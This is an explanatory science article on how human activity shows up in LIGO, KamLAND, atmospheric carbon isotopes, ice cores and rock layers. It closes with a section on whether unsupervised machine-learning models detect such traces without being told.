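LIGO has two detectors, at Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space from events such as collisions between black holes. Each detector has two arms 4 kilometres long and uses laser light travelling between mirrors to measure changes in the difference between the arms' lengths. The mirrors hang from several stages of pendulums to isolate them from the ground, but vibrations can still disturb the measurement.

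Seismometers at both LIGO sites record noise from human activity. *Long term study of the seismic environment at LIGO* reports that near Livingston it comes especially from logging machinery, and *Reducing the effect of seismic noise in LIGO searches* (2011) attributes the extra weekday noise near Hanford to traffic. Repaving the main highway near Hanford cut the effect of trucks on the detector by about half, according to *Environmental Influences on the LIGO Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2014).

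Trains shake the ground mainly at frequencies below 10 Hz, too low for the part of the data in which LIGO looks for gravitational waves. Glanzer, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Noise in the LIGO Livingston Gravitational Wave Observatory due to Trains*, explain how the disturbance gets in anyway. A little laser light scatters off a mirror, bounces off some other surface and rejoins the main beam. If the train makes that surface move at speed v, the stray light adds noise at a frequency of up to

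f = 2v/λ

where λ is the laser's wavelength, 1,064 billionths of a metre. A surface moving at just 27 millionths of a metre per second therefore produces noise at about 50 Hz, well inside LIGO's range. Parts of the detector can reach such speeds when the ground shakes them at a frequency at which they naturally vibrate.

The railway passes about 3 kilometres from the end of one of Livingston's arms. The team searched the seismometer records from LIGO's third observing run for strong motion at 1–3 Hz that lasted more than two and a half minutes, and counted 791 trains, though the count would include anything else that shook the ground in this way. Freight wagons have regularly spaced axles, so a passing train presses on the ground in a steady rhythm. The lowest frequency of this rhythm was usually between 0.5 and 1 Hz, which corresponds to a speed of 9 to 18 metres per second if a typical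 wagon is 18 metres long.

The gravitational-wave data contain much less detail about the trains. Each passing train produced a few bursts of noise, probably because different parts of the detector vibrated at different moments. The noise was most closely related to ground motion at around 2 Hz in the building where the two arms meet. Glanzer and colleagues suspect a baffle there, a plate installed to catch stray light.

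Engineers have since damped several of the baffles' vibrations. *Analysis of LIGO glitches* (2025) examined Livingston's next observing run, in which logging caused unusually strong ground motion, and found that human activity no longer contributed meaningfully to the bursts of noise it studied. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts* (2026) still associates the largest group of noise bursts at Livingston with ground motion, but not specifically with people. Human activity therefore leaves a much weaker trace in the gravitational-wave data, though it still appears in the seismometer records that scientists keep alongside them.

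People could also disturb LIGO through gravity. A person's body pulls very slightly on the nearest mirror, and no material can shield the mirror from that pull. The physicist Kip Thorne and the movement scientist Carolee Winstein calculated the size of the effect while LIGO's buildings were being planned. As Thorne and Winstein (1998), in *Human gravity-gradient noise in interferometric gravitational-wave detectors*, explain, smooth walking matters little because it changes the pull too slowly. The problem is the abrupt start and end of each shift of weight from one foot to the other, which take about a fiftieth of a second. Using measurements of people walking across force-sensing plates, they estimated the noise between 2.5 and 25 Hz as

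√S_h(f) ≈ (0.6 × 10⁻²³ Hz^(−1/2)) × (10 Hz/f)⁶ × √[Σᵢ (10 m/rᵢ)⁶]

where S_h is the strength of the noise at frequency f, and rᵢ is the distance from the i-th walker to the nearest of the detector's mirrors. They expected this to be correct to within a factor of three.

According to the formula, halving the distance makes a walker's noise eight times stronger. The number of people matters less because their steps are not synchronised, so ten people at the same distance produce only about three times as much noise as one. Thorne and Winstein concluded that a single person walking 5 metres from a mirror could noticeably worsen the data from an advanced detector, and recommended keeping people at least 10 metres away. The same distance would also be enough for slammed doors and fists striking walls. For vehicles they recommended 30 metres, mainly because of the jolt when a car brakes to a stop.

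These figures are predictions, and the exclusion zones are meant to keep the effect out of the data. If it did appear, it would show that someone was walking nearby, but little about who they were or where they were going.

### Japan's reactors in a neutrino detector

KamLAND is a balloon 13 metres across, filled with 1,000 tonnes of liquid, beneath Mount Ikenoyama in Japan. It detects antineutrinos, which nuclear reactors emit in huge numbers as the fragments of split atoms decay. These particles usually pass through matter, including the reactor's shielding and the mountain.

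Occasionally an antineutrino strikes a proton in the liquid and turns it into a neutron and a positron. The positron immediately produces a flash of light. An atom captures the neutron about 200 millionths of a second later, on average, which produces a second flash. The pair of flashes distinguishes antineutrinos from most other events.

Japan's power reactors are typically about 180 kilometres from the KamLAND detector and normally supply more than 97% of the reactor antineutrinos that reach it. The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant supplied 28% of these antineutrinos until an earthquake shut it down in July 2007, according to *Geoneutrinos (and reactor neutrinos) do not visibly decay* (2026). *Antineutrino Science in KamLAND* (2014) describes a sudden drop in detections at that time and another after the March 2011 earthquake.

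The second drop lasted much longer. Gando, Gando and colleagues (2013), in *Reactor On-Off Antineutrino Measurement with KamLAND*, explain that a review of nuclear safety standards after the Fukushima accident led to a long shutdown of the whole Japanese nuclear industry. At the lower energies that KamLAND uses to study the Earth's interior, the expected number of reactor events was 327 in the first part of the experiment, which ended in 2007, 232 in the second, and 49 in the third, which began in 2011. The third part also used a smaller volume of liquid, so the shutdown explains only part of the fall.

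The detector is slow to reveal changes in reactor output because it registers few antineutrinos. Gando and colleagues report 2,611 events in 2,991 days, including some from other sources. That is about 26 a month, with a random variation of about plus or minus five, so even a halving of the rate would take around a month to show clearly. The total also doesn't identify which plant has closed.

Smaller changes in the reactors' output are detectable over longer periods. In *KamLAND neutrino spectra in energy and time*, Fogli, Lisi and colleagues compared early monthly data with records of reactor power and found significant signs that the antineutrinos varied with it. However, they already had those records, and KamLAND's own scientists also use the power companies' operating records to calculate how many events to expect.

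The shutdown helped geologists, much as the lockdowns helped seismologists. Uranium and thorium inside the Earth emit antineutrinos, but those from reactors normally make them hard to count. With the reactors off, Gando and colleagues estimated that 116 of their events came from the Earth. They also improved the upper limit on the power of a hypothetical natural reactor in the Earth's core by a factor of 1.7, to 3.1 trillion watts. More of Japan's reactors have restarted in recent years, according to *Search for Diffuse Supernova Neutrino Background in the Full KamLAND Dataset* (2026), so the background from reactors has been increasing again.

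### Machinery, custom and policy

The train signals at LIGO and LEP reveal mostly machinery. Ground motion near Livingston shows that something long and heavy passes by, and LEP's magnet data show that something draws large currents except in the early morning. The LEP pattern appeared every day of the week, so it contains no obvious day of rest. Berkeley's magnetometer data reveal somewhat more, because the change between Wednesday and Sunday reflects a human calendar. Recognising that calendar would take several weeks of data, enough to see the change repeat every seven days.

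Satellites measure NO2 in the same way across many cities, so the data reveal local customs. Someone who knew nothing about religion could use them to divide the 112 cities into three groups by day of rest. Knowing a city's group gives about 1 bit of information by the entropy formula, or roughly 115 bits for all the cities. The true total is lower because neighbouring cities usually share a day of rest. The data don't show why people rest on that day or what they believe.

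KamLAND's data show the effects of a policy, but the policy itself is harder to infer. Antineutrinos don't show whether a reactor stopped because of damage or because officials kept it closed. After 2011, so many reactors were shut down for so long that damage from one earthquake is unlikely to explain all of it, but a fuel shortage might have looked much the same. The lockdowns present a similar problem. NO2 and seismic noise both fell in spring 2020, so someone with both records could rule out a faulty instrument and conclude that people had become less active, but they would still have to learn about the virus from another source.

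## How has burning fossil fuel marked the climate record?

Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, unlike nitrogen dioxide and ground vibrations, which disappear soon after people stop producing them. A sample of today's air therefore reflects more than two centuries of burning coal, oil and gas. Chemists can tell that the added carbon came from fuel because it differs slightly from the carbon that was already in the air.

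### How chemists know the carbon came from fuel

The longest series of direct measurements of atmospheric CO2 comes from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where Charles David Keeling began sampling the air in March 1958. NOAA's *Trends in CO2* gives an average of 429.12 parts per million (ppm) there for July 2026, up from 427.87 a year earlier. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) projects a global average of 427.7 ppm for 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level.

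People emit more than enough carbon dioxide to explain the increase. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, expects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, including those from clearing forests. One ppm of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so these emissions would raise the concentration by about 5.6 ppm if they all stayed in the air. The expected rise is only 2.2 ppm. Plants and the oceans absorb much of the rest, 49% on average over the past decade.

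Three other measurements rule out sources that these totals don't quite exclude, such as volcanoes or the ocean. One is the amount of oxygen in the air, which burning reduces. It is falling by about four molecules per million molecules of air each year. Volcanoes and a warming ocean would add carbon dioxide without using up a matching amount of oxygen.

The other two measurements compare isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 99% of carbon is carbon-12 and 1% is carbon-13, while roughly one atom in a trillion is carbon-14. Chemists express the share of carbon-13 as

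delta-13C = 1000 × (R_sample/R_standard − 1)

where R is the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12. Plants take up carbon-12 slightly more readily, and fossil fuel formed from ancient plants, so it has a low delta-13C. Graven, Keeling and Rogelj (2020), in *Changes to Carbon Isotopes in Atmospheric CO2 Over the Industrial Era*, give a range of −44 to −19 parts per thousand for fuels. The air's own value fell from −6.6 in 1850 to −8.4 in 2015, and most of that drop came after 1950.

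Living plants are low in carbon-13 too, so burning forests could also have lowered the air's delta-13C. Scientists can tell forest carbon from fossil fuel carbon by measuring carbon-14, which forms in the upper atmosphere and decays by half every 5,700 years. A tree that died recently still has most of its carbon-14, while coal has none.

| Source of added carbon dioxide | Oxygen in the air | Carbon-13 share | Carbon-14 share |
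|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel | falls | falls | falls |
| Forest clearing | falls | falls | changes little |
| Volcanoes | changes little | changes little | falls |
| Ocean | changes little | changes little | falls slightly |

Only fossil fuel fits all three measurements. Delta-13C can also roughly indicate which fuel people burned, because natural gas is about −44 and coal about −24. Researchers have used such differences, together with other measurements, to estimate how much of a city's carbon dioxide came from gas and how much from petroleum.

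### The arithmetic of dilution

The chemist Hans Suess reported in 1955 that tree rings from the industrial era contained less carbon-14 than expected, because carbon from fossil fuel had diluted the carbon-14 in the air. Scientists now call this dilution the Suess effect, and use the same name for the fall in carbon-13. His result came three years before Keeling started work on Mauna Loa, and was some of the first evidence that burning fossil fuel was changing the atmosphere.

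Scientists report carbon-14 as Delta-14C, which works like delta-13C but includes a correction for the preferences of plants and other natural processes. A value of zero is close to the pre-industrial level, and −1000 means no carbon-14 at all, so fossil fuel is at −1000. Suppose that air contains C ppm of carbon dioxide with a Delta-14C of Δ, and that someone adds x ppm from fuel. The amount of carbon-14 stays the same, but it is now spread over more carbon, so

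change in Delta-14C = −(1000 + Δ) × x/(C + x)

Adding 1 ppm of fossil carbon dioxide to air that contains 425 ppm and has a Delta-14C of zero lowers the Delta-14C by 1000/426, or about 2.35 parts per thousand. Laboratories can typically measure Delta-14C to within two or three parts per thousand, so 1 ppm of fossil carbon is about the least they can detect in a single sample. The effect weakens as carbon dioxide accumulates. In 2015, the same 1 ppm lowered the value by about 2.6 parts per thousand.

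A calculation based on dilution alone overstates the long-term change. Carbon dioxide rose from about 285 ppm in 1850 to 400 ppm in 2015, and if the extra 115 ppm had all been fossil carbon that stayed in the air, Delta-14C would have dropped by nearly 290 per mil. Graven and colleagues simulated the same period without nuclear weapons tests and found a drop of only about 130 per mil. The drop was smaller because the air constantly exchanges carbon with plants and the sea. Much of the fossil carbon has moved into them, and older carbon that still contains carbon-14 has replaced it. For the same reason, delta-13C has fallen less than simple mixing would predict.

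Over a single city there is much less time for this exchange, so the formula works well in reverse, and researchers can calculate how much fossil carbon a city added by comparing its air with clean air from upwind. A team in Heidelberg has done this since 1986, using a station in the Swiss Alps for comparison. Similar carbon-14 measurements in California, and later for the United States as a whole, were consistent with officially reported emissions.

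Plants take their carbon from the air, so a leaf can serve as an air sample. For *Fading of the 14C bomb peak* (Hajdas, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), students and colleagues collected more than 150 samples of leaves, flowers and grass over about ten years. Fossil carbon had typically diluted the carbon-14 in city trees by 2–3%. The dilution was about 3% in a tree beside a busy Zurich street and 1.1% in a nearby park. In leaves from Bangkok it was 10.5%, which corresponds to nearly 50 ppm of extra carbon dioxide from fuel. That figure is rough, because the team used Swiss mountain air as the clean reference for every site. A rowan berry from a 2008 wedding bouquet was also low in carbon-14, and the team concluded that the tree had probably grown beside a road or a car park.

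### The bomb tests

Nuclear weapons tests raised the share of carbon-14 in the air, the opposite effect to burning fossil fuel. Hydrogen bombs release neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, much as cosmic rays do naturally. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the tests produced carbon-14 about a hundred times faster than nature does. The annual average of Delta-14C in the Northern Hemisphere peaked at 835 in 1964–65, when the air had more than 1.8 times its natural share of carbon-14.

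The largest nuclear tests took place shortly before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended most testing above ground. After the peak, Delta-14C fell steeply as the carbon-14 from the tests spread into plants and the sea. By the 1990s this mixing had slowed, and fossil fuel became the main cause of the decline, which continued at about 5 parts per thousand a year. According to simulations by Graven and colleagues, the value in 2015 would have been about 150 parts per thousand higher without fossil fuel burning.

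The difference in atmospheric carbon-14 between the hemispheres shows where people tested nuclear weapons and burned fossil fuel. Most tests were in the Northern Hemisphere, so the north at first had much more carbon-14 than the south. The air then mixed, and today the north has slightly less because most fossil fuel, which contains no carbon-14, is burned there.

Laemmel, Geissbühler and colleagues (2026), in *Radiocarbon in atmospheric CH4 and CO2 at Jungfraujoch in 2019-2024*, report recent values from a research station 3,500 metres up in the Swiss Alps. The annual average fell from −2.0 in 2019 to −12.7 in 2024. This is slower than the earlier decline, but until 2023 the team took samples in the morning, when polluted air from below may sometimes have reached the station and made the values too low.

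The same samples also contain carbon-14 from nuclear power plants. The most common type of reactor releases carbon-14 mainly as methane, and the air contains so little methane that even small releases noticeably raise the proportion of carbon-14 in it. Delta-14C in methane averaged 381 in 2024, about as far above the natural level for carbon dioxide as bomb carbon had raised carbon dioxide in the 1970s. Individual samples reached up to 767, and the team attributes the highest values to large releases from nuclear plants in the region.

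### What happens to radiocarbon dating

Archaeologists date wood, cloth and bone by how much carbon-14 has decayed since the plant or animal died. Adding carbon without any carbon-14 has the same effect on a new object as the passage of time. The apparent age, in years, is

age = −8033 × ln(1 + Delta-14C/1000)

At the 2024 value of −12.7, a leaf that grew in clean Alpine air that summer already appears to be about 100 years old.

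Graven (2015) calculated in *Impact of fossil fuel emissions on atmospheric radiocarbon* that if fossil fuel emissions kept growing quickly, atmospheric Delta-14C would fall below −100 by 2050 and reach −250 in 2100. New material in 2050 could then have the same carbon-14 content as something from the year 1050, and by 2100 it would appear more than 2,000 years old. With rapid cuts after 2020, Delta-14C would have levelled off at around −15. A new T-shirt would then seem only about 100 years old, according to Imperial College London's *Fossil fuel emissions will complicate radiocarbon dating, warns scientist*.

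Graven predicted that Delta-14C would cross zero between 2019 and 2030, and at the Alpine station it had done so by 2019. The most extreme forecast for 2100 now looks less likely, though. Total emissions grew by an average of 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before, and CSIRO expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026. In one of Graven's intermediate scenarios, emissions peak around 2040 and Delta-14C reaches −80 in 2100. This corresponds to an apparent age of about 670 years, which would still be a serious problem for anyone dating an object of unknown origin.

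Forensic scientists face a related problem because new material no longer has the excess carbon-14 left by the bomb tests. That excess has allowed them to check the vintage of wine and whisky, estimate the age of human remains and identify illegal ivory, because anything with a high Delta-14C must have grown after the tests began. Biologists have the opposite worry, because deep cuts in emissions would stop the yearly decline in Delta-14C that they use to measure how quickly soil or human cells renew themselves.

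### Why the lockdowns barely show

The 2020 lockdowns reduced seismic noise and nitrogen dioxide within days. They also reduced carbon dioxide emissions, which Le Quéré, Jackson and colleagues (2020) estimated were down by about 17% at the lowest point in early April 2020, in *Temporary reduction in daily global CO2 emissions during the COVID-19 forced confinement*. The concentration of carbon dioxide kept rising because the remaining emissions were still adding to it, though more slowly.

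Fossil emissions fell by 5.7% over the whole of 2020, the largest drop CSIRO marks since 1960. The break-up of the Soviet Union led to a fall of 3.3%, and the financial crisis to one of 1.5%. Emissions before the pandemic were about 37 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so the drop was roughly 2.1 billion tonnes. The air already contained about 3,200 billion tonnes, so the cut was equal to less than a tenth of a percent of that amount, or 0.27 ppm. If plants and the sea would have absorbed half of the CO2 that was not emitted, the concentration ended the year only about 0.14 ppm lower than it would otherwise have been.

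Natural variation in atmospheric CO2 is much larger than the effect of the lockdowns. At Mauna Loa the concentration rises and falls by about 6 ppm every year as northern plants grow and decay. The annual increase also varies, partly because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that reduces how much carbon the land takes up. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* reports that atmospheric CO2 rose by 3.73 ppm in 2024, about 1 ppm more than in 2023. That difference is around seven times the effect of the lockdowns.

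Forecasters can predict some of this variation, but not precisely enough to detect a change of 0.14 ppm. Betts, Jones and colleagues, in *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, expected an increase of 2.37 ± 0.55 ppm. So the global concentration shows the long history of fuel use but is a poor guide to what people did in any particular year. The fall in oil use in 2026, which CSIRO thinks is probably a short-term response to the conflict in Iran, will be even harder to see, because a 0.4% drop in fossil emissions comes to about 0.02 ppm.

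### Roman lead in Greenland ice

Much older human activity can leave a clearer yearly record if the material falls out of the air quickly and stays where it lands. Snow builds up on Greenland in annual layers, which gradually turn to ice. The Romans got much of their silver by smelting lead ores, which released lead into the air. Wind carried a small amount of it to Greenland.

McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice*, measured lead in an ice core covering 1100 BCE to 800 CE, with more than one measurement for each year, and used a model of the winds to estimate how much lead Europe emitted. Emissions rose as the Phoenicians expanded across the Mediterranean, and increased faster when Carthage and Rome mined in Spain. They fluctuated with wars and political unrest during the Roman Republic and peaked under the Empire. Emissions dropped sharply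 at the time of two great plagues, in the second and third centuries CE, and stayed low for more than 500 years.

The silver content of Roman coins fell over the same period, which supports the link to mining. But matching the lead record to individual wars requires already knowing when they took place. The ice alone shows only that something released lead for centuries and then largely stopped. A plague, a war and an exhausted mine would all look much the same. A change in the winds, or a new mine closer to Greenland, could also alter the amount of lead in the ice even if total production stayed the same.

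In *Pan-European atmospheric lead pollution*, McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2025) estimated that mining and smelting released more than 500,000 tonnes of lead during the nearly 200 years when the Roman Empire was at its height, and that breathing it lowered the average person's IQ by 2.5 to 3 points. To get from lead in the ice to IQ, they used a model of the winds, an estimate of how much airborne lead ends up in children's blood, and modern studies of how lead in the blood affects intelligence. The ice provides only the first number in this calculation, and almost everything about people comes from the medical research.

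### The disputed dip of 1610

Carbon dioxide trapped in Antarctic ice may contain a trace of the deaths of perhaps 50 million people from disease, war and enslavement after Europeans reached the Americas. Forest grew back on abandoned farmland, taking carbon out of the air. A widely used ice core from Law Dome, on the Antarctic coast, showed carbon dioxide falling by 7 to 10 ppm between about 1570 and 1620. *Defining the Anthropocene* (Lewis and Maslin, 2015) proposed the low point, in 1610, as a possible start date for a geological age shaped by humans.

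A newer Antarctic ice core, Skytrain, shows a gradual fall in CO2 instead of a sudden one. King, Bauska and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact*, measured air from the core for the years 1450 to 1700 and found a decline of about 0.5 ppm a decade from 1516 to 1670. They think the sharp dip in the Law Dome record may come from a few unusually low measurements.

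This undermines 1610 as a date but not necessarily the link to the Americas. Even under the most extreme assumptions, regrowing forest could not have removed carbon as quickly as the Law Dome record implied, whereas the slower decline is consistent with large changes in land use. The decline totaled nearly 8 ppm over a century and a half, about what people now add in three or four years. But the world was fairly cool at the time, and a cooler climate can itself change how much carbon the land and sea hold. The concentration alone can't separate these causes, so the case for a human trace relies on historical estimates of how many people died and how much land they had farmed.

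### What the rocks would show

Ice cores cover a very small part of the Earth's history, and most human traces will not last nearly as long as the planet. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked whether anyone could detect an industrial civilisation that had existed millions of years ago. They strongly doubt that one existed, and named the idea after intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. Answering their question requires working out what our own traces would mean to someone who had never heard of us.

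Buildings and bones would probably not reveal a civilization that existed many millions of years ago. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and geologists can examine only a tiny fraction of any ancient landscape. Very few animals become fossils. There are only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaur specimens, and a species that had existed for as short a time as ours might have left none. Schmidt and Frank conclude that direct evidence is unlikely to survive from more than about four million years ago.

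Chemical traces are more widespread, but the layer holding them would be thin. Mud on the deep seabed builds up by at most a few centimetres per thousand years, so 300 years of industry would leave about one centimetre, which burrowing animals would blur. Carbon from burned fuel would lower the layer's delta-13C, and the oxygen isotopes in its shells would indicate warming. Machine-learning models can also detect this warming in modern weather maps. The layer would contain extra metals and altered nitrogen. Many species would disappear from the record above it, and the remains of rats and cats would appear on continents where they had not lived before.

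Most of these changes have also happened without people. About 56 million years ago, during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a large amount of carbon entered the air and oceans, perhaps within 5,000 years. Temperatures rose by 5–7 °C, delta-13C dropped by more than 3‰, several metals became more abundant, and 30–50% of one group of seabed organisms died out. The probable cause was molten rock that heated carbon-rich sediments. Schmidt and Frank found that nearly all the known changes were similar in direction and size to those expected from modern industry.

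Geologists usually can't date ancient rocks to within a few centuries, so a carbon release that took 300 years may look like one that took several thousand. This makes speed a poor way to tell fossil fuel burning from a natural release, even though carbon is entering the air much faster now. A better clue would be many changes at once that don't share an obvious natural cause. For example, warming can explain extra erosion and a loss of oxygen in the sea, but not a rise in gold, platinum and rare earths at the same time.

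Some materials would be much stronger evidence. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests looking for plastics in deep sediments and odd geological structures left by large mines. Schmidt and Frank add synthetic chemicals, which often contain equal numbers of left- and right-handed molecules, whereas living things nearly always make only one kind. A nuclear war could leave plutonium-244, which has a half-life of 80.8 million years and no known natural source except exploding stars. But nobody yet knows how long plastics or most synthetic chemicals last in sediment.

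These materials also reflect the particular path that human technology took, and another industrial species might never have made them. Many such species might release carbon, but volcanic activity can release it too. Even a layer full of plastic would show that someone could produce long chains of carbon on a huge scale, but not what the plastic was for or who had wanted it.

Apparent evidence of nuclear technology can also have a natural cause. Like spent reactor fuel, uranium ore in Gabon contains fission products and less uranium-235 than normal. A natural chain reaction in wet rock caused this about two billion years ago.

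## Do machine-learning models find these traces without being told?

Machine-learning models often detect human traces that nobody told them to look for, but a person usually has to work out what caused them. For example, a model learning to fill gaps in the Barcelona seismometer's recording would lower its log loss by picking up the two-minute cycle of the traffic lights, and it could do this without any concept of cars, roads or traffic lights.

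### How gap-filling picks up patterns

In *A Self-Supervised Approach for Minimal-Annotation Hydroacoustic Data Exploration*, for example, Raumer, Marmoret and colleagues (2026) trained a model on underwater microphone recordings made in the Indian Ocean between 2009 and 2024. They turned the recordings into 128-second spectrograms, which are pictures of how loud each frequency is from moment to moment. The training program divided each one into 196 squares, hid half of them and scored the model on how well it filled them in.

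The team expected this to work especially well for whale calls. A whale repeats nearly the same call many times, so a model can predict much of the hidden part of a picture from the visible part. Survey ships fire airguns repeatedly to map the rock under the seabed, so those shots should also be easy for a model to learn.

The model's score was the average squared difference between the true brightness y and the predicted brightness ŷ. This is closely related to log loss. If a model assumes that its errors follow a bell curve of fixed width σ, then

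log loss = constant + (y − ŷ)²/(2σ² ln 2)

so reducing the squared error also reduces the log loss. Squaring makes strong signals count for much more than weak ones. A model that misses a trace completely pays a hundred times less if the trace has a tenth of the amplitude. Faint human traces may therefore go unlearned even when they are perfectly regular.

### Sorting sounds and vibrations

Some models detect human activity because researchers trained them to. Tian and colleagues trained a model to count vehicles along a telephone cable in Texas. To give it examples of background noise, they looked through late-night recordings by hand and kept only those without visible vehicles. The model's success is therefore weak evidence of what a model would find without such training.

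Clustering is a better test, because a clustering program groups similar recordings without any labels. Raumer and colleagues applied it to their trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to summarise each sound. The sounds came from a microphone near the island of Mayotte that had picked up whales, an undersea volcano, ships, airguns and quarry blasts. The program produced 317 clusters. A person then looked at pictures of eight typical examples from each cluster and matched the cluster to one of 15 kinds of sound or to noise, which took less than an hour for all of them. Each kind was named after its source if the person recognised it, and otherwise after the sound's shape in the picture.

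The clusters identified whale calls and earthquakes about as well as two existing detectors. The team did not make this comparison for ships or airguns, so it is less clear how well the method separates human sounds from one another.

*Urban seismic noise identified with deep embedded clustering using a dense array* (Snover, 2020) studied vibrations caused by people in Long Beach, California. An oil and gas survey had placed about 5,200 seismometers there, in an area of 7 by 10 kilometres that included motorways, an airport and a working oil field. The study turned 161 hours of the survey's recordings into about two million spectrograms, each four seconds long. A neural network learned to compress each spectrogram from 4,800 numbers to 14 and then rebuild it from those 14. A clustering program sorted the compressed versions into five groups.

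Snover chose five groups partly by guessing what the data contained. Snover hoped to find motorway traffic, aircraft and the survey's own trucks, which shook the ground on purpose, and allowed two more groups for anything unknown.

Of the three expected sources, the program clearly picked out only the trucks. Their vibration rose steadily from 20 to 80 Hz over 40 seconds, and the program divided this sweep among four groups, in the same order each time. One of those groups also contained vibrations from the oil field that wavered between 28 and 38 Hz every five seconds, possibly from a set of pumps. Snover found a steady hum elsewhere in the city that may have come from rotating machinery. Motorway traffic did not form a group of its own, probably because many vehicles passed at once and their vibrations overlapped.

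So one source ended up in four groups, and two unrelated sources shared a group. The program had sorted the vibrations by frequency, which only sometimes sorts them by cause. It also lacked the best clue that a vibration is human, which is its daily and weekly pattern. Snover had scaled every four-second recording to the same maximum size, which removed the difference in loudness between day and night, and four seconds is too short to show a weekend.

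Natural and human signals can separate more cleanly. In *Hierarchical exploration of continuous seismograms with unsupervised learning* (2021), Steinmann, Seydoux and colleagues analysed two days of recordings from one station near the North Anatolian Fault in Turkey. Their program started with every short stretch in its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups, which let the team examine the result at any level of detail. At a broad level, the team linked one of four groups to earthquakes and the other three to a mixture of human and other background noise. At a finer level, they found a burst of about 200 similar events, and some high-frequency signals that they attributed to people.

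Steinmann and colleagues emphasise that clustering doesn't provide meaningful labels. Researchers add them afterwards, by checking when the signals in a group occurred and what they looked like. The program also had to put each stretch of recording in a single group, even if a lorry had driven past during an earthquake.

A cluster can easily suggest the wrong cause, as two studies of disasters show. In June 2017 a landslide near Nuugaatsiaq, a small town in Greenland, caused a tsunami. In *Clustering earthquake signals and background noises in continuous seismic data*, Seydoux, Balestriero and colleagues (2020) analysed a recording made earlier that day by a seismometer 30 kilometres from the landslide. Their program began with ten groups and reduced them to four. Two of these held more than 90% of the recording and appeared to be background noise. Another contained 171 similar events that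 became increasingly frequent before the landslide. These included 97% of the warning tremors that other researchers had found by searching for a known signal shape.

The second study concerned the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Turkey in 2023. Clustering revealed tremor-like vibrations between 1 and 5 Hz that had resumed six months before the earthquake. *Low-frequency tremor-like episodes before the 2023 MW 7.8 Türkiye earthquake* links them to cement quarrying rather than to a natural warning like the one in Greenland. In both cases the program found a real, repeating signal that preceded a disaster, but people needed other information to identify whether the source was a slipping mountainside or a quarry.

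Disturbances in gravitational-wave detectors are hard to sort into the right groups. *Unsupervised Deep Learning Method for Clustering KAGRA O3GK Transient Noise Data* (2026) compared three clustering methods on short bursts of noise from KAGRA, a detector in Japan. The best scored 0.37 for normalised mutual information, which runs from 0, when the groups are unrelated to the reference categories, to 1, when they match exactly. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups in advance. Human activity may cause some of these bursts, just as trains disturbed LIGO, but the low score suggests that the groups would not reliably show which ones.

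### Guessing the year from a map

Climate scientists have trained neural networks to predict the year from a map of temperatures. Their training labels are dates and include nothing about fuel or pollution.

Barnes, Toms and colleagues built on their 2019 version in *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network* (2020). They used 29 climate simulations running from 1920 to 2099, all with similar greenhouse gas and pollution levels. Each simulation gave one map per year, showing that year's average temperature at 4,050 points around the world. They trained a small network, with two layers of 20 units, on 23 of the simulations. The weather in any given year differed between simulations, so memorising the weather of 1997 in one would not help with the others. The network had to find what maps of the same year had in common.

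The team then gave it maps of real temperatures from 1956 to 2018. They repeated the training 21 times, and each time the correlation between the guessed and true years was above 0.9. Guesses were poor for simulated years before about 1960, when warming had changed the maps less.

A network could date the maps just by noticing that the whole world gets warmer. To rule that out, Barnes and colleagues subtracted each year's global average from its map and trained new networks on what was left. These networks still put the real years in order far better than chance, but their guesses were about 30 years too late. One network dated the 1985 map as 2016. The error seems to come from the simulations, in which the land in the 1980s was too cold compared with the oceans.

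The team also traced each guess back through the network to see which places had influenced it most. Eastern China was important for maps from about 1970 to 2020, especially around the turn of the century, when pollution was cooling the region while most of the world was warming. The network had learned to associate a relatively cool eastern China with dates around 2000. It had no pollution data, and the researchers supplied that explanation from what they already knew about the region.

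The method worked less well for rainfall. Most of the networks could not put real rainfall maps in order until the researchers removed the global average. Average rainfall differed systematically between the real data and the simulations, so it was a misleading clue for real maps even though it had worked in the simulations.

Warming is also detectable in a single day's weather. The decade to 2018 was about 0.7 °C warmer than the period from 1951 to 1980. That is about a quarter of the typical daily variation at any one place, but about twice the typical variation in the global average, because local ups and downs largely cancel out. Climate scientists used simulations to find the combination of one day's temperatures around the world that best predicts the annual global average, then applied it to real weather. Every day from late March 2012 to August 2019, when the data ended, fell outside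 the range for 1870–1950. When they removed each day's global average and added humidity over land, all but 3.5% of those days still fell outside that range.

These results are strong evidence that human influence on the climate is easy to find in ordinary weather data, but weaker evidence that a model would find it without being told, because people chose what to predict and provided simulations that already included the effects of emissions. The single-day test shows only that the weather has moved outside its earlier range. Attributing the change to people requires separate evidence, such as the carbon isotopes in the air.

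### Large models of the ground

Foundation models are large models that developers train once, usually on unlabelled data, and then adapt to many tasks. Several now exist for measurements of the Earth, and what each could learn about people depends heavily on the form of its data.

SeisLM, for example, learned from seismic recordings without being told where or when any earthquake had occurred. According to *Foundation Model-Assisted Full Waveform Inversion* (2026), each recording lasted 30 seconds and contained 100 readings a second, enough to capture vibrations up to 50 Hz, which include most of the noise from road traffic and underground trains. But 30 seconds is too short to contain one cycle of Barcelona's traffic lights, and far too short to show daily or weekly traffic patterns. The model could learn the vibrations traffic produces from moment to moment, but it would need the date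 and time of each recording to learn when people drive.

SeisLM's training task also affects which patterns are useful. The program hid parts of each recording, and the model had to pick the correct content for each gap from a set that included content from other moments. A machine's steady hum barely changes from moment to moment, so recognising it should help little with that choice. Recognising a passing lorry should help more, because its signal changes as it approaches and drives away.

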